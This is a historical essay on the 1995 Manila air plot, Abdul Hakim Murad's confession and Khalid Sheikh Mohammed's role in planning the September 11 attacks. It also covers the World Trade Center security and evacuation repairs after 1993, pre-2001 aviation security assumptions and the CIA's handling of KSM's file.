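In her closing statement to the congressional hearings in October 2002, Hill said that prosecutions had taken individual terrorists off the streets, but that the masterminds often remained out of reach. In 1996 a New York jury did convict the mastermind of the Manila plot, Ramzi Yousef, along with Murad and Shah, but Yousef's uncle, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, remained at large.

### What Murad said in 1995

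Murad was an old friend of Yousef's and had trained as a pilot. *1000 Years Timeline* (2023), published on the journalist Peter Lance's website, places Murad at flight schools in Texas, New York, North Carolina and California between November 1991 and July 1992. Lance is a fierce critic of the FBI's record before September 11, and his work needs to be read with that in mind, but other accounts also describe Murad as a pilot.

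Under questioning in Manila, Murad described the plot against the airliners and said he was to be one of the five men who would plant the bombs. He also mentioned the idea of crashing a plane into CIA headquarters in Virginia. This has become the best-known fact about the Manila case because it seems to show that a prisoner described the method of September 11 more than six years in advance.

The Commission examined two records from 1995 in note 33 to the fifth chapter of its report. One was Murad's first taped confession, in which he referred to an idea of crashing a plane into the CIA's headquarters. The other, which Lance supplied, appeared to be a Philippine National Police report of an interrogation. In that report, Murad said he had been thinking of hijacking a commercial aircraft to do this. He said the idea had come up in a casual conversation with Yousef and that they had no specific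 plan for carrying it out.

Later descriptions disagree about what sort of plane he meant. In a summary of terrorism cases in Salon (2004), two of the plotters discuss a small plane. The Joint Inquiry refers to an aircraft "laden with explosives" in describing how intelligence agencies reported the idea in 1995. Hill's testimony about the same document, printed in the Senate and House Intelligence Committees' *Joint Inquiry into Intelligence Community Activities Before and After the Terrorist Attacks* (2004), mentions only an aircraft. Philstar's report on the 2006 trial of the al Qaeda member Zacarias Moussaoui describes a plot to hijack an airliner and use it as a missile.

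The two versions of the plan call for different defences. A small plane full of explosives is much like a truck bomb, and defending against it would mean watching private airfields and the airspace around important buildings. A hijacked airliner needs no bomb, and the defence has to begin with the passengers and the cockpit. The police report supports the airliner version, but an official who heard of the idea second-hand could easily have pictured a small plane.

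Philstar also describes the men as al Qaeda militants who were "plotting" the attack, but both claims are uncertain. The Commission called Bin Laden's link to the Manila plot cloudy at best, and Murad described the attack on the CIA as something he and a friend had talked about.

Murad later alleged that the Philippine police had tortured him. If they did, his confession is poor evidence of what he and Yousef intended, but it is still good evidence of what officials had heard by early 1995, which is what matters in judging whether the American government had a warning.

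### The larger version, after 2001

After the September 11 attacks, Philippine officials began to recall more. Fox News' *U.S. Knew of Suicide Hijack Threat in 1995* quotes two of them. Delfin, a police intelligence officer, said he thought of Murad's disclosures as soon as he saw the attacks on television. Rodolfo Mendoza, who had overseen the interrogations, remembered Murad saying he would hijack a commercial plane and crash it. In this account, Murad and Yousef had discussed the Pentagon as well as the CIA, but still had no specific plan.

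In his 2003 book *1000 Years for Revenge*, Lance published a claim by some Philippine officials that Murad had confessed in February 1995 to a broader idea. Murad reportedly said that he and Yousef had discussed attacking several targets, including the World Trade Center, with hijacked airliners flown by Middle Eastern men trained in the United States. If Murad said this, the Philippine police had something close to an outline of September 11 within weeks of the fire.

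The Commission looked for support for this version and reported in note 33 that it had found no evidence from before the attacks that Murad told interrogators about other pilots in training, or that his casual conversation with Yousef had covered any target except the CIA. The officer who gave Lance the longer account claimed to have passed the extra information to American officials. Lance told the Commission in March 2004 that the officer had declined to identify those officials. The Commission saw no sign that anyone in the American government had written the information down or circulated it.

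Popular accounts often omit this note and repeat the larger version as if the police had recorded it in 1995. The officer may be telling the truth about a conversation that nobody wrote down. But the police were questioning an accomplice of the man who had bombed the World Trade Center two years earlier, and if the accomplice had named the same buildings as a target, they would have had every reason to put it in their report. The report that Lance himself supplied mentions only the CIA.

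The added details also match what became widely known in September 2001. The officials may still not have lied, because Murad had trained at American flight schools himself, and someone who remembered one such pilot could have come to remember several. KSM told interrogators that he never discussed the planes operation with Murad, whom he considered a minor figure. This is weak support for the Commission's view, because KSM also claimed that Murad's only role in Manila was to deliver $3,000. The Commission rejected that claim as "not credible" because physical evidence tied Murad to the centre of the plot and KSM had contradicted himself about Murad's role.

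### What American officials did with the statement

Even the smaller version was useful information. In December 1994, a few weeks before the fire, Algerian militants had hijacked an Air France airliner and threatened to crash it into the Eiffel Tower. French forces stormed the plane in Marseilles and killed the hijackers. Two unconnected groups had therefore thought of crashing an aircraft into a target at almost the same time, and one of them had managed to seize a plane.

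The Joint Inquiry found that both the FBI and the CIA knew about the idea of attacking CIA headquarters. FBI agents interviewed Murad themselves in April 1995. But prosecutors charged him only over the plan to bomb the airliners, leaving out the attack on the CIA and the assassination of the Pope because both were still at the "discussion" stage. Agents who had worked on the case told the inquiry that it was about a plan to blow up twelve airliners and that the rest was not relevant to the prosecution. The inquiry's staff searched the FBI's case files and found almost no references to attacking the CIA.

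Dietrich Snell, one of the prosecutors, explained the reasoning to the New York *Daily News* a few weeks after September 11. *Cover Up Chapter Eighteen* (2007), also on Lance's website, reproduces the interview. Snell said that his office took Murad seriously but that the attack on the CIA "was not something that we focused on". He said the Manila plot was fundamentally different from September 11 because its whole point was for the bombs to explode after the bombers had got away.

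Prosecutors had good reasons to leave the idea out of the indictment. A conspiracy requires an agreement to commit a crime, and Murad had described only a conversation. Including it would have given the defence something to attack and would hardly have lengthened his sentence. The gap in the files is harder to justify, because an idea too vague to prosecute can still be worth recording where the next investigator will find it. The FBI seems to have used the prosecutors' test to decide what to record as well.

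Snell later led the Commission staff team that investigated the September 11 plot, so the staff behind the Commission's judgement of Murad's statements included one of the people who had set them aside. This is a reasonable objection to how the Commission chose its staff, but a weaker objection to note 33. A single document from before September 2001 would be enough to refute the note, and Lance, who had a strong incentive to produce one, gave the Commission a document that supports it.

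Murad's idea was missing from the FBI's case files, but it was known outside the Bureau. The FAA received information about the threat and briefed American and major foreign airlines. The Joint Inquiry does not make clear whether the briefing covered the proposed attack on the CIA or only the bombs.

In July 1995 the intelligence agencies described the plot against the twelve airliners in a National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative kind of report they produce together, and noted that the plotters had considered attacking the CIA's headquarters with an aircraft. The FAA drafted the part on civil aviation, noting that the plotters had chosen their method by studying airport security in the region. The FAA warned that if terrorists in the United States were as methodical, they would find "serious vulnerabilities in the security system for domestic flights".

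Within about six months of the fire, Murad's statement about crashing a plane into a government building was included in an estimate for senior officials that also warned about domestic flights. But the estimate mentioned the idea as one detail of a foreign bombing plot, and the Joint Inquiry found that the intelligence agencies never went on to assess how likely such an attack was.

By 2001, few of the people who could have used this information were thinking about it. The FBI agent in Phoenix who warned headquarters that July about suspicious students at American flight schools knew of the plan to crash a plane into the CIA, but not of other reports about aircraft as weapons. The head of the FBI headquarters unit that dealt with radical fundamentalists told the inquiry that he did not know of such reports. Sandy Berger, President Clinton's national security adviser from 1997, remembered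 hearing of the idea but not any specific threat or alert about it.

### KSM takes the idea to Bin Laden

KSM's account of how the Manila plot led to September 11 begins with the failure of the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. He told interrogators it had taught him that bombs and explosives could be problematic, and that he needed a more novel form of attack. The Manila plot must have strengthened that opinion, since a fire in the kitchen where his partners kept their chemicals had ruined a year's work.

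KSM said that he and Yousef had asked themselves what drove the American economy. He regarded New York as the country's economic capital, so it became the main target, and he added California for similar reasons. While working on the Manila plot, the two men began to think about using aircraft as weapons, and as early as 1995 they speculated about striking the World Trade Center and the CIA's headquarters. He insisted that this was only an idea at the time.

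Murad and KSM each said he had talked with Yousef about crashing a plane into the CIA, Murad in 1995 and KSM in 2004. This is the closest thing to a link between Murad's confession and the attacks of 2001. The two accounts fit together well, but they are not fully independent, because newspapers had been writing about Murad's statement since 2001 and KSM's interrogators would have known about it when they questioned him.

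After Yousef's arrest, KSM kept travelling. In 1995 he visited Sudan, Yemen, Malaysia and Brazil. In Sudan he failed to see Bin Laden but met Mohammed Atef, al Qaeda's military chief. In January 1996, knowing that American officials were after him, he left Qatar for Afghanistan. Bin Laden arrived from Sudan a few months later, and Atef arranged for KSM to meet him in the mountains at Tora Bora.

KSM was not close to Bin Laden. In one interrogation he admitted that he probably got the meeting because of his nephew's fame, but in another he played this down. At the meeting, he described the 1993 bombing, the Manila plot and the plan against cargo aircraft, then proposed a new operation in which al Qaeda would train pilots to crash planes into buildings in the United States.

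KSM needed al Qaeda because the new plan called for a larger group than Yousef's five bombers in Manila, who had expected to survive. The men had to be willing to die, and some had to be able to fly an airliner. KSM claimed that he would have been just as happy to work with another organisation. The Commission doubted this because trained men who were ready to die were much harder to supply than money, and it found no evidence that he had offered the plan to anyone else.

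KSM said that Bin Laden was interested in the cargo plan but wanted to change it to include a suicide attacker. Snell thought that the use of suicide attackers made September 11 fundamentally different from the Manila plot. KSM's account suggests that Bin Laden could provide them, because his organisation had volunteers for suicide attacks.

### The ten-aircraft plan

In the most ambitious version KSM described, hijackers would seize ten aircraft. Nine would crash into targets on both coasts, including the buildings attacked on September 11, the headquarters of the CIA and the FBI, nuclear power plants, and the tallest buildings in California and Washington State. KSM would be on the tenth, where he would kill all the adult male passengers, land at an American airport and give a speech condemning American support for Israel, the Philippines and repressive Arab governments.

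The Commission thought this plan showed KSM's ambitions better than his talk of economics did, and called it theatre with KSM as the "self-cast star". KSM said al Qaeda's leaders were lukewarm about it because they doubted that such a large and complicated plan would work.

Another prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, gave the opposite account. He said that KSM had presented a smaller plan and that Bin Laden had urged him to enlarge it, asking why anyone would use an axe when he could use a bulldozer. The only possible support the Commission found for this account was a suggestion by Khallad, an al Qaeda member who worked on the operation, that Bin Laden might have expanded the original idea. Neither Abu Zubaydah nor Khallad claimed to have been at the 1996 meeting. There is no good way to choose between KSM's version, which flatters KSM, and Abu Zubaydah's, which flatters Bin Laden.

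Nothing came of the proposal for two years after the meeting. KSM had turned down Bin Laden's invitation to join al Qaeda, and he tried and failed to reach the war in Chechnya. He then helped Bin Laden's men by collecting news articles and working on their outdated computers. He said the bombing of the American embassies in East Africa in August 1998 convinced him that Bin Laden was serious about attacking the United States. Bin Laden approved the proposal, apparently at Atef's urging, in late 1998 or early 1999. KSM gave interrogators both dates. In March or April 1999, Bin Laden summoned him to Kandahar to tell him that al Qaeda would support the proposal, which its members now called the planes operation.

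KSM may not deserve all the credit he claimed for the planes operation. CIA director George Tenet told the Joint Inquiry about a 1996 study by Atef on hijacking American planes and destroying them in flight. American intelligence learned of it from a foreign government after the attacks. The Commission, which was not certain that the study existed, noted that Atef had reportedly rejected traditional hijackings because they were meant to win the release of prisoners and would not kill enough people. He had not yet thought of flying the planes into targets. Tenet thought that Yousef's and KSM's unrealised plans might have influenced the study. If so, al Qaeda's leaders were considering the failed Manila plot as a model around the time KSM met them, and perhaps before.

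### The Manila plot inside the planes operation

In the spring of 1999, Bin Laden, Atef and KSM dropped the tenth plane and the speech and drew up a list of targets. Bin Laden chose four men for suicide missions. Two, Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi, were Saudis who already had American visas. The other two, Khallad and Abu Bara, were Yemenis. American consular officials had turned down Khallad's visa application, apparently because his documents were incomplete, and KSM concluded that Yemenis would find it much harder than Saudis to enter the United States.

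KSM did not want to lose the two Yemenis, so he split the operation in two. The Saudis would help crash hijacked planes into targets in the United States. The Yemenis, who would need no pilot training, would hijack American airliners on Pacific routes and blow them up in the air, killing themselves as well. The Commission called this second part a refinement of KSM's old Manila plot. KSM wanted all the planes, in America and Asia, to crash or explode at about the same time.

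Khallad and Abu Bara went to Malaysia in December 1999, and Khallad took flights in the region to study their security, much as Yousef and KSM had done in 1994. Hazmi and Mihdhar joined them in Kuala Lumpur before flying on to Los Angeles. In the spring of 2000 Bin Laden cancelled the Asian part of the operation, evidently because he thought it would be too hard to coordinate with the attacks in the United States.

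If this account is right, for about a year the planes operation included an updated version of the plan that Philippine police had broken up in 1995. The arrests in Manila and Islamabad had stopped that attempt, but KSM still had the plan. He revived it because of a visa problem, once he had found people who could carry it out. By 1999 he had also changed it so that the bombers, who were supposed to escape in the 1994 version, would die in the attack. The Pacific plan was later dropped because of a problem with timing.

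### How much to believe

Most of the story from the Tora Bora meeting onwards comes from prisoners. The Commission warned its readers about this in a box near the start of the chapter. It had seen only written reports based on what the interrogation sites sent back. It could submit questions but had no control over whether, when or how they were asked. Officials also refused to let it talk to the interrogators, saying this might disrupt the interrogations.

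KSM was an unreliable witness even when he was not under pressure. After September 11, while still free, he told the Al Jazeera reporter Yosri Fouda that an al Qaeda "reconnaissance committee" had identified 30 targets in the United States. He later admitted making this up so that the operation would seem bigger. He claimed to have been among the first to argue for attacking the United States, but the Commission disagreed. He also said that he had considered killing Rabbi Meir Kahane in North Carolina in the 1980s, which the Commission thought might be "mere bravado". In one interrogation he said that Bin Laden preferred to hit the Capitol, and in a later one that Bin Laden wanted to hit the White House.

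The public learned how the CIA had treated KSM only after the Commission had finished its work. Documents the government released in 2009 showed that interrogators had subjected him to waterboarding, a form of near-drowning, 183 times in March 2003, the month he was captured. The summary of the Senate Intelligence Committee's study of CIA interrogations, published in December 2014, reported that KSM had invented information and later withdrawn some of it, saying he had told his questioners what he thought they wanted to hear. The CIA had also destroyed videotapes of Abu Zubaydah's interrogation and had never told the Commission they existed.

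These disclosures weaken the story without showing that it is false. The Commission cites interrogation reports for KSM's lesson from 1993, his 1996 proposal and the ten-aircraft plan. Those reports date from July 2003 or later, at least three months after the waterboarding. But he was still in secret detention and knew what could happen if he stopped talking. He liked to exaggerate, and he had learned to give his questioners what they wanted. Both habits would favour a simple account in which he alone developed the Manila plot into the September 11 attacks.

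Agreement between prisoners is also weaker evidence than it seems, because questioners can unintentionally pass details from one to another. Khallad confirmed that there had been a plan for the Pacific, but he too was a prisoner. The evidence from before September 11 is more reliable, but it covers some parts of the story much better than others.

| Step in the story | Evidence from before September 11 | Evidence from prisoners afterwards |
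|---|---|---|
| KSM sends money to the 1993 bombers | FBI report on the transfer, March 1993 | KSM |
| Yousef's group prepares to bomb airliners | Flight 434, the Manila apartment, Murad's confession, the 1996 trial | KSM |
| Yousef discusses crashing a plane into the CIA | Murad's taped confession and the police report | KSM |
| KSM proposes using trained pilots in 1996 | None cited by the Commission | KSM alone |
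| Bin Laden approves the plan by spring 1999 | American visa records from April 1999 fit the date | KSM, inconsistently |
| Al Qaeda plans a Pacific attack, then cancels it | None cited by the Commission | KSM on both points; Khallad on the plan |

According to visa records, Hazmi and Mihdhar obtained their visas on 3 and 7 April 1999, and Khallad applied under a false name on 3 April. These dates fit KSM's timing, but the records cannot show what the men had been told about their mission or whose idea it was. His account of the 1996 meeting has no comparable support. It is plausible, because the attack happened and the Commission found him to be its principal architect, but he could have given too early a date or described his proposal as more complete than it was.

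These doubts do not affect what officials could have known in 1995. By the end of that February, they had proof, none of it from KSM, that Yousef had gone from bombing a garage in New York to plotting to bomb airliners over the Pacific, and that he had started on another plan within weeks of losing his workshop.

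## What was repaired after the failed plots

The World Trade Center was open again by the end of March 1993. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, the two-state agency that built and ran the complex, then spent years repairing the weaknesses the bomb had exposed. *Testimony of Alan Reiss* (Reiss, 2004) put the cost at more than $250 million. Reiss had directed the department that ran the towers, so he was defending his own work, but he gave the 9/11 Commission an itemised list.

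About $100 million of the total was not simply a response to the bomb. Before 1993, the Port Authority had started fitting the towers with sprinklers, at a cost of $68 million. It spent another $34 million on the underground shopping concourse, where growing crowds had made quick evacuation harder.

### Keeping bombs away from the towers

Before the bombing, up to 2,000 vehicles could park beneath the complex. According to the 9/11 Memorial & Museum, the Port Authority then ended public parking and surrounded the site with bollards and 250 heavy planters. It also installed barriers at the truck entrances that could stop a moving vehicle, which Reiss said was unheard of at a commercial office building in 1993. Guards photographed drivers and inspected trucks, tenants had to carry identity cards, and the complex had more than 200 security cameras. The New York State Museum's *A Preface to September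 11, 2001* describes 600-pound containers, which were never needed, placed on the plaza to direct a blast upwards if somebody found a bomb nearby.

The danger from the garage was known before the bombing. The Port Authority PBA, the union of the agency's police officers, says that from 1985 the force recommended banning public parking or inspecting vehicles at random, and that the agency ignored the advice. The union has an interest in saying so, but a Manhattan jury later agreed that the Port Authority had disregarded warnings about the garage. New York's highest court eventually overturned the verdict, ruling that the agency had governmental immunity. The 1993 bombing mainly changed how much expense and inconvenience the Port Authority would accept for security.

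Security consultants still considered a bomb the greatest threat, so the new operations centre was built as far as possible from the truck docks. The evidence of the 1990s supported their view, since the New York landmarks plot and the embassy attacks relied on bombs.

### Lights, alarms and drills

The 1993 explosion had knocked out the public address system and the cooling for the emergency generators. When the power company cut the electricity so that firefighters could work safely, the stairwells lost all their lighting. Tens of thousands of people had to find their way down through smoke in the dark.

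The Port Authority added a third power supply from New Jersey, put batteries in every other stairwell light, and painted the steps and handrails with luminous paint. It installed a new alarm system with duplicate controls and gave the volunteer fire wardens on each floor flashlights and whistles. It also paid for a repeater that strengthened the fire department's radio signals inside the towers. The fire department asked that the repeater stay off until needed because it could interfere with radios elsewhere in Lower Manhattan.

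Some of the cheapest repairs proved more useful than the $70 million alarm system. On September 11 the first aircraft damaged the equipment that carried announcements in the North Tower. *Occupant Behavior, Egress, and Emergency Communications* (Averill, Mileti and colleagues, 2005) found no evidence that anyone in the offices there heard an announcement. The study, part of the federal building investigation by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), drew on more than 1,000 interviews with survivors. In the South Tower the loudspeakers worked before the second aircraft hit, and at about 9:00 staff used them to tell people to go back to their offices.

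The stairwell batteries cost $1 million. A third of the survivors from the North Tower and 17 percent of those from the South Tower told interviewers that the luminous markings had helped them. The share may have been higher in the North Tower because it lost its lights after the South Tower fell. In the 9/11 Commission's *Heroism and Horror*, some survivors credit the markings with saving their lives.

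The drills are harder to judge. The Port Authority held them at least twice a year, and 66 percent of occupants surveyed by NIST remembered taking part in one during the year before the attacks. Nearly all of those people had learned where the nearest stairwell was. But about half of all occupants had never used a stairwell in the complex, because the wardens only gathered people in the corridor. In places the stairs shifted sideways along passages with smoke doors, and these passages had confused people in 1993. The Port Authority added signs, but the drills did not cover the passages, and they confused people again in 2001. Some evacuees told the 9/11 Commission's staff that the drills had been extremely useful, while others said they had not helped at all.

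Reiss acknowledged that the evacuation procedures had not changed after 1993. They were still designed for an ordinary fire, with people near it going down at least three floors and everyone else staying put. There was a good case for moving only the people near the fire. In computer simulations by Averill and colleagues, moving the 600 people closest to a fire took between 4 and 11 minutes, while emptying a full tower took well over an hour and a half even with no damage. Many of the injuries in 1993 had happened during the evacuation. The emergency manual had chapters on floods, gas leaks and political demonstrations, but did not specifically address an aircraft hitting a tower, although an army bomber had crashed into the Empire State Building in 1945 and killed 14 people.

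The Port Authority also had no plan for rescuing people above a fire. In 1993 police helicopters had lifted a few people from the roofs, and some tenants concluded that roof rescue was part of the evacuation plan. Officials later considered roof rescue and rejected it, but nobody told the tenants or warned them that the doors to the roof were locked. After the second aircraft hit the South Tower, people on the upper floors lost time climbing, some of them misled by their memory of 1993, while one stairwell down was still passable, at least at first. Only 18 people from the impact floors or above are known to have escaped by that stairwell.

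### Four hours and one hour

The 1993 evacuation took more than four hours. In 2001, most people who were able to leave did so in under an hour, and the 9/11 Commission said the Port Authority's changes had greatly aided the evacuation. EHS Today's *1993 WTC Bombing Probably Saved Lives on 9/11* (2004) reports a similar conclusion from researchers at Columbia University.

The towers were much emptier in 2001 than in 1993. The first aircraft hit at 8:46 a.m., before many people had arrived for work. Averill and colleagues estimated that about 17,400 people were inside the two towers, compared with about 50,000 in 1993. To estimate how long it would have taken to evacuate more people in 2001, they scaled up the roughly 100 minutes that the last survivors of the North Tower needed to get out.

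| Evacuation | People in the two towers | Time to empty them |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | About 50,000 | About 4 hours, and 8 for the last people in the lifts |
| 2001, as it happened | About 17,400 | About 100 minutes for the last survivors |
| 2001, if full but without visitors | About 40,000 | More than 3 hours (estimate) |
| 2001, if full and with visitors | About 51,000 | More than 4 hours (estimate) |

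With a crowd as large as the one in 1993, the improved towers might have taken about as long to empty as the old ones had. That comparison may understate the effect of the repairs. *Have We Learned the Evacuation Lessons*, a commentary in Fire Engineering, argues that only about 40,000 people were in the towers in 1993. If so, the estimate for 2001 is somewhat better than the actual time for 1993. Conditions also differed, since smoke filled the stairwells in 1993 and the aircraft had damaged them in 2001. Still, the smaller number of people in 2001 probably explains most of the drop in evacuation time from four hours to one.

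The repairs made the stairs easier to use. Sixteen percent of the 2001 survivors had also been there in 1993, and nearly everyone who compared the two evacuations remembered the first as slower and more stressful. Over 99 percent of the people below the impact floors got out in 2001. But Averill and colleagues calculated that if each tower had held about 20,000 people, around 14,000 might have died, even with the same lights and signs.

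Many people in the South Tower also survived by ignoring their instructions and leaving between the two impacts. Some took the lifts, which they had been taught in drills never to do. The investigators credited these decisions with saving roughly 3,000 lives. Some survivors left at once because of their experience in 1993, including one who reported having learned then not to trust the Port Authority's announcements. Others who remembered the bombing waited for instructions.

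### Borders and the FBI

In 1993 immigration inspectors were still checking travellers against a paper terrorist watchlist. After the bombing, Doris Meissner, the new head of the Immigration and Naturalization Service, gave the State Department money to start computerising it. The 9/11 Commission found that by 1998 officials had used the list to turn away 97 suspected terrorists at American ports of entry.

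This was an improvement, though nobody knows how many of the 97 were planning an attack. The list could stop only people who had already been identified and were travelling under a listed name. Inspectors told the Commission they had not known that running a passenger's name was a check for terrorists. The Service began work on systems to track foreign students and record when visitors left the country, but finished neither. One of the best-known successes at the border, the arrest in December 1999 of a man arriving from Canada to bomb Los Angeles airport, owed more to an alert customs inspector's questions than to the list.

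The FBI expanded its Joint Terrorism Task Forces, in which its agents worked with local police and other agencies. The first, set up in New York in 1980, had proved useful in the 1993 investigation. By September 2001 there were 34, but most were short of staff and followed the priorities of their local FBI office. Many police departments saw little reason to assign an officer full-time.

The FBI's counterterrorism budget tripled in the mid-1990s but stayed roughly level from 1998 to 2001, the years in which al Qaeda approved and prepared the planes operation. Spending levelled off even though the Bureau had in 1998 made national and economic security, including counterterrorism, its top priority for the first time. In 2000 the FBI still had twice as many agents working on drugs as on terrorism. New agents spent three days of their 16-week course on counterterrorism and counterintelligence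 combined.

Officials disagreed about who was to blame. Some said the FBI's leaders would not move people off drug and violent crime cases. Others blamed Congress and the White House budget office for not understanding what the Bureau needed. It probably also mattered that the FBI judged its offices largely by arrests and convictions, since an agent could spend years watching suspects without producing either.

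### Why the FAA worried about bombs

The FAA considered a bomb on board a greater danger than a hijacking because nobody had hijacked an airliner inside the United States for a decade, airport checks were better at finding guns than explosives, and bombs killed more people. In December 1988 a bomb had destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. The Manila air plot of 1995 also involved bombs.

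In July 1996, TWA Flight 800 exploded near Long Island. Eight days later, President Clinton announced a commission on aviation safety and security under Vice President Al Gore. In remarks printed in Clinton (1996), *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, the president said that nobody yet knew why the aircraft had crashed, but he asked Gore for a plan within 45 days to install machines that could detect the most sophisticated explosives. FlightGlobal notes that people wrongly believed a bomb had caused the disaster, so an accident helped strengthen a policy that was already aimed at bombs.

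The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security published its *Final Report to President Clinton* in February 1997. The Los Angeles Times' *Tougher Security, Safety Rules for Airlines Proposed* reported that its 53 recommendations included better bomb detection. Gore's commission warned that terrorists now had targets inside the United States and identified a new danger from missiles fired at aircraft from the ground, but it did not discuss suicide hijackings. Airlines applied almost all of its recommendations to international flights, whereas all four aircraft that al Qaeda seized in 2001 were on domestic routes.

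The panel had asked the FBI and CIA to give the airlines the names of known terrorists. Four years later, the FAA's no-fly list had 12 names, including Khalid Sheikh Mohammed's. The State Department's list had about 60,000, but the longtime head of the FAA's security division told the 9/11 Commission that he had never heard of it until a hearing in 2004.

The treatment of suspicious passengers is the clearest case of a rule designed for the wrong attack. Before 1997, airline staff searched their hand luggage more thoroughly. When a computer system took over the selection, the FAA dropped these extra searches, mainly to avoid discrimination and delays. From then on, airlines only checked a selected passenger's hold luggage for explosives, or kept it off the aircraft until the passenger had boarded. This was a sensible precaution against a bomber who wanted to survive, as Yousef had on Flight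 434.

On September 11 the computer selected eight of the 19 hijackers, and an airline employee at the check-in desk picked out two more, bringing the total to more than half. But the airlines were guarding against passengers who put a bomb on a plane and stayed behind, so being selected did not stop hijackers who boarded the planes themselves.

### What crews were taught

Under the Common Strategy, flight crews learned to cooperate with hijackers, land the aircraft, and leave the rest to the police or the military. The FAA had based this advice on scores of hijackings since the 1960s, in which the hijackers usually wanted asylum or the release of prisoners. Its records showed that the longer a hijacking lasted, the more likely it was to end peacefully, so a pilot who fought back would have risked everyone's life needlessly.

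All of this depended on the hijackers wanting to live. One FAA official told the 9/11 Commission that "suicide wasn't in the game plan", and the training material did not say what to do if hijackers became violent. The 1994 hijacking of the Air France airliner by Algerians had been a warning that hijackers might be willing to die, but it was one case against decades of experience to the contrary.

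The same assumption weakened the other defences on board. Early in 2001 people in the industry discussed stronger cockpit doors, but these would be of little use while crews were willing to open them. The head of the security committee at the pilots' union said in response that he would open even a vault door if hijackers had a noose around a flight attendant's neck. None of the government's 33 armed air marshals guarded domestic flights.

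Past experience does not excuse every gap in airport security. Government tests had repeatedly shown that checkpoints missed even obvious test items, a serious fault whether an attacker had a bomb or a gun. The Transportation Department's inspector general blamed pressure from airlines to keep costs down, and a longtime FAA security official summed up the airlines' attitude to regulation as "decry, deny and delay". In 1993 officials had rejected a proposal to ban all knives, partly because the extra alarms would have lengthened the queues.

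### The same target by another route

Most of these repairs guarded against the method attackers had used last. The Port Authority kept vans away from the towers because a van had carried the first bomb, and airlines held back unaccompanied luggage because a bomb in a suitcase had destroyed Pan Am Flight 103. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed (KSM) kept the World Trade Center as a target but switched to attacking it with hijacked planes.

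Khalid Sheikh Mohammed said he turned away from bombs because the 1993 attack had disappointed him. There is no good evidence that the planters forced him to use aircraft, and he might have made the same choice if the garage had stayed open. The absence of a second truck bomb at the towers is therefore little evidence of how well the barriers worked.

Defending against the last method of attack was still worthwhile, because terrorists often reuse methods. In January 2000 al Qaeda tried to attack an American destroyer in a Yemeni harbour with a boat full of explosives, but the boat sank under the weight and nobody on the American side noticed. That October its men used the same method in the same harbour against the USS *Cole* and killed 17 sailors.

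Some of the repairs were useful whatever the method of attack. People could follow a lit stairwell to escape a bomb, a fire or an aircraft, and officials could use the watchlist to stop a known terrorist whatever he planned to do. These repairs could reduce the number of deaths even in an attack nobody had foreseen, but they could not keep an airliner out of the towers.

To prevent the September 11 attacks, someone would have had to start from the target and ask how else the same people might reach it. The Port Authority was well placed to ask, since it ran both the towers and Newark airport, where one of the four hijacked flights took off. But the airlines were responsible for the checkpoints, under rules written by the FAA, whose job was to protect passengers rather than office buildings. The FBI and the CIA were responsible for finding out what Yousef's associates wanted to do next.

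## How the search for patterns fell between agencies

Between them, the agencies knew a good deal about Yousef's associates, especially KSM. But hardly anyone had the job of strategic analysis, which means studying many cases together to work out an enemy's aims and methods.

The CIA's Counterterrorist Center was the obvious place to search for patterns, but the FBI had the case files and the witnesses. Richard Clarke chaired a White House group that brought the counterterrorism agencies together, but he and his staff could not see the internal information of the CIA, the FBI or the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004), James Pavitt, who ran the CIA's clandestine operations, said that everyone involved was responsible for tracking suspects across borders. The head of the CIA's Bin Laden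 unit recalled that in one such case he did not think it was his job to decide what should be done.

### A fugitive's file

In January 1996 a federal grand jury indicted KSM for the Manila air plot, and after that American officials treated him mainly as someone to arrest. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005) describes what happened to his file. The office, the agency's internal watchdog, wrote the report to judge whether individual officers should be held accountable for their performance. The CIA released the full report in 2015 with names and many passages redacted.

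Until 1996 one branch of the Counterterrorist Center covered all Sunni extremists. That year the Center set up a separate unit for Bin Laden. Its managers did not consider KSM an associate of Bin Laden, so his case stayed with the old branch. The head of that branch complained that the new unit had taken his most experienced officers and left him six or seven. Those who remained also had to deal with the crash of TWA Flight 800 and the bombing of an American military housing complex in Saudi Arabia. The branch organised several failed attempts to seize KSM in Qatar, and after January 1997 it did no active work on him.

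In late 1997 the Center gave KSM's file to its new Renditions Branch, which helped the FBI find indicted terrorists abroad and bring them to trial. Officers later defended this as the logical place for a man wanted on an American warrant. The branch was suited to catching him, but it did no analysis. The CIA officer who tracked KSM there from 1998 believed that the FBI had the lead. The FBI agent in New York who had pursued KSM since 1995 also considered it an FBI case, not one he shared with the CIA. The CIA officer was also looking for Abdul Rahman Yasin, the missing 1993 bomber, and gave Yasin priority because he had more information about him. By his own account, KSM was a low priority until after September 11.

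The government was still trying hard to capture KSM. The State Department offered $2 million for information leading to his arrest in 1998, and by 1999 CIA cables put the reward at $5 million. The Center sent out hundreds of requests for information about where he was travelling and whom he was meeting. But according to the CIA Office of Inspector General, the Renditions Branch had little apparent interest in "who he was and what he might be planning".

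In the autumn of 1998 the CIA widely distributed a report that KSM had joined Bin Laden's organisation in Afghanistan, and people in the Renditions Branch, the Bin Laden unit and the Center's analytic group all read it. Yet in August 1999, a few months after Bin Laden had approved the planes operation, the Bin Laden unit left KSM off its list of Bin Laden's lieutenants. Several of the officers who had written about his links to al Qaeda had moved to other jobs by then. The unit also began telling CIA stations abroad to send any news of him to the Renditions Branch.

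### Four reports about one man

In the year before the attacks, the CIA received four pieces of information about Khalid Sheikh Mohammed. The 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red* describes them as clues that nobody put together.

| Date | What the CIA learned | What it would have meant beside the others |
|---|---|---|
| September 2000 | "Khalid al-Shaykh al-Ballushi", whose name means that he came from Baluchistan, was a key lieutenant in al Qaeda | Yousef's uncle and partner now had Bin Laden's men and money behind him |
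| April 2001 | "Mukhtar", an associate of the al Qaeda figure Abu Zubaydah, was evidently involved in planning attacks | KSM was working on something at that moment |
| 12 June 2001 | "Khaled" was recruiting people to travel, including to the United States, where colleagues would meet them, and carry out attacks for Bin Laden | The attack might come inside the United States, and some of those involved were already there |
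| 28 August 2001 | Mukhtar was KSM's nickname | One man was behind all of these reports |

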